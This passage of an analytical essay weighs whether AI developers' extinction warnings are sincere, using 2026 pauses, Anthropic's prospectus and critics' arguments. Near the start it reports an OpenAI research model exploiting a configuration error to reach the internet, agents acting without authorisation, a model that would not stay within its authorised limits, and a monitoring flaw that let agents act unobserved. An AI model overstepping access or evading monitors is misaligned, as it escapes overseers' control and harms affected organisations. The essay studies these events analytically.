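In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had blocked internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The pause lasted at most eleven days, since the Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the public release of a newer model,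 GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Other appeals concerned the whole industry, including the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that laboratory employees had written to the government in July. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on their pace, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei compared AI with commercial aviation, a competitive industry that developed a strong safety culture, and that he wanted more time for "operational excellence".

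#### Which readings do these decisions fit?

The strong reading fits the incidents worst. After each one, the company involved stopped or delayed something valuable, and neither company announced that it would go faster because the danger had grown. Better evidence for the strong reading comes from earlier, when several founders started their companies because they feared AI. But they believed the technology would be safer in their hands, which explains their decision without assuming they were indifferent to death.

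Anthropic's decision in February is the best evidence for the middle reading. The company made pausing depend on its lead over its rivals, which makes sense if a pause achieves little when a rival is close behind. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's share-sale documents the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluding that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. But a developer in a stag hunt would also wait for the others to pause, because it cares about the catastrophe. Anthropic also paused some of its work in August, even though its rivals were close.

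The weak reading fits the pauses if they were shorter than the danger warranted. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so two weeks of sales are worth about $2.6 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, that equals the expected loss from a one-in-30-million chance of killing everyone. Leaving aside what customers would lose, a two-week pause that cost the company all its sales for that period would still benefit humanity if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 30 million. Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, puts the chance of extinction at more than one in ten within a decade. Anyone who agrees with him should want much longer pauses than these, if longer pauses would make the world at least slightly safer.

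A pause by one company might not do that if its rivals carried on. It would also postpone the benefits of AI, which matter a great deal in Bostrom's calculation. But outsiders couldn't confirm that OpenAI had made its own systems safe. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the repairs when they published their report on 22 October.

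### Why did they pause?

A company can have several reasons to pause after its agents hack strangers, and only one of them involves extinction.

| Motive | Why the company pauses | What would distinguish this motive |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of extinction | The incident shows that it controls its systems less well than it thought | It also pauses over dangers that have hurt nobody and that outsiders can't see |
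| Liability for smaller harms | The victims can sue | It spends on safety roughly in proportion to likely damages |
| Reputation | Customers avoid a supplier they don't trust | It pauses only when the public finds out |
| Fear of regulation | A voluntary pause may prevent a stricter law | It loses interest when a law becomes unlikely |

A company that cared only about profit would take many of the same precautions as one that feared the end of the world, because smaller harms can also hurt its business. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might have a claim against it. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage AI safety could damage its brand, business and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

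OpenAI's decisions in September are the best available evidence for distinguishing between the motives. The research model gained only limited access to the internet, so damages alone hardly explain why the company stopped training all its most capable models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from internal tests, not customer complaints. Both decisions fit a sincere fear of losing control. But the company was under intense public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each reason mattered.

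Resuming training doesn't prove that the companies were insincere either. Down To Earth lists the prospect of great benefits and the race with rivals among developers' reasons for continuing, but it also describes a belief that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, much as engineers can't fully test a spacecraft on the ground. Somebody who believed this would keep training models to reduce the risk. Down To Earth compares this approach to walking as close as possible to the edge of a cliff to see what the jump looks like.

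Two people can also agree about the danger and respond in opposite ways. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone but stayed at the company. If the people least willing to take the risk keep leaving, companies will increasingly consist of people willing to accept it, and could act less cautiously without anyone changing their mind.

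### Are the warnings marketing?

All of this assumes that company leaders believe what they say. If they don't, the fine print argument isn't needed to explain why they build, because a developer that privately puts the risk near zero has an ordinary reason to do so. Some critics say that a company claiming its product could destroy the world is advertising the product's power. Others share Ferguson's suspicion that the leading companies want protection from competition. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks whether a few dominant companies should define safety standards for the world.

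The blogger Scott Alexander replied to these critics in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He also considered the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present problems such as plagiarism and water use. He thinks all these claims are clearly false.

He first argues that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to warn people about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

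Alexander also shows that some leaders gave the same warnings long before they had anything to advertise. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, he took part in a recorded debate with Yudkowsky about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate.

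This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell a product, but weaker evidence about why companies publicise such fears today, since a sincere warning can still be good for business. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that a firm can gain from regulation that also makes everyone safer. The survey question covered severe loss of power as well as extinction, so it doesn't show how many researchers expect everyone to die.

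A leader's sincerity doesn't settle what a company will do, either. Alexander repeats a story from the New Yorker about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. As he remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. The simple models give each developer a single D, but people with very different priorities were competing to make OpenAI's decisions.

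### What the investors were told

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

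A company has legal reasons to tell investors about every serious risk, so the warning alone doesn't prove that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. But Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions extinction only briefly and plays down the danger. If Anthropic talked about extinction mainly to impress investors, it would have had good reason to emphasize it there.

Mowshowitz also notes in passing that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The same is true of every other investment. A person with $10,000 to invest would lose it whether she had bought shares in Anthropic or in a supermarket, and $10,000 is too little for her choice to affect the risk. Fear of extinction might persuade her to spend the money instead of saving it, but it gives her almost no financial reason to prefer the supermarket.

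The middle reading therefore describes small investors better than it describes developers. A bankruptcy or large lawsuit would make Anthropic's shares worth less than the supermarket's, so shareholders have a reason to press the company to avoid both. They have no such reason to press it to avoid causing extinction, although the company depends on their money. Investors had provided Anthropic with $141 billion by the end of June 2026.
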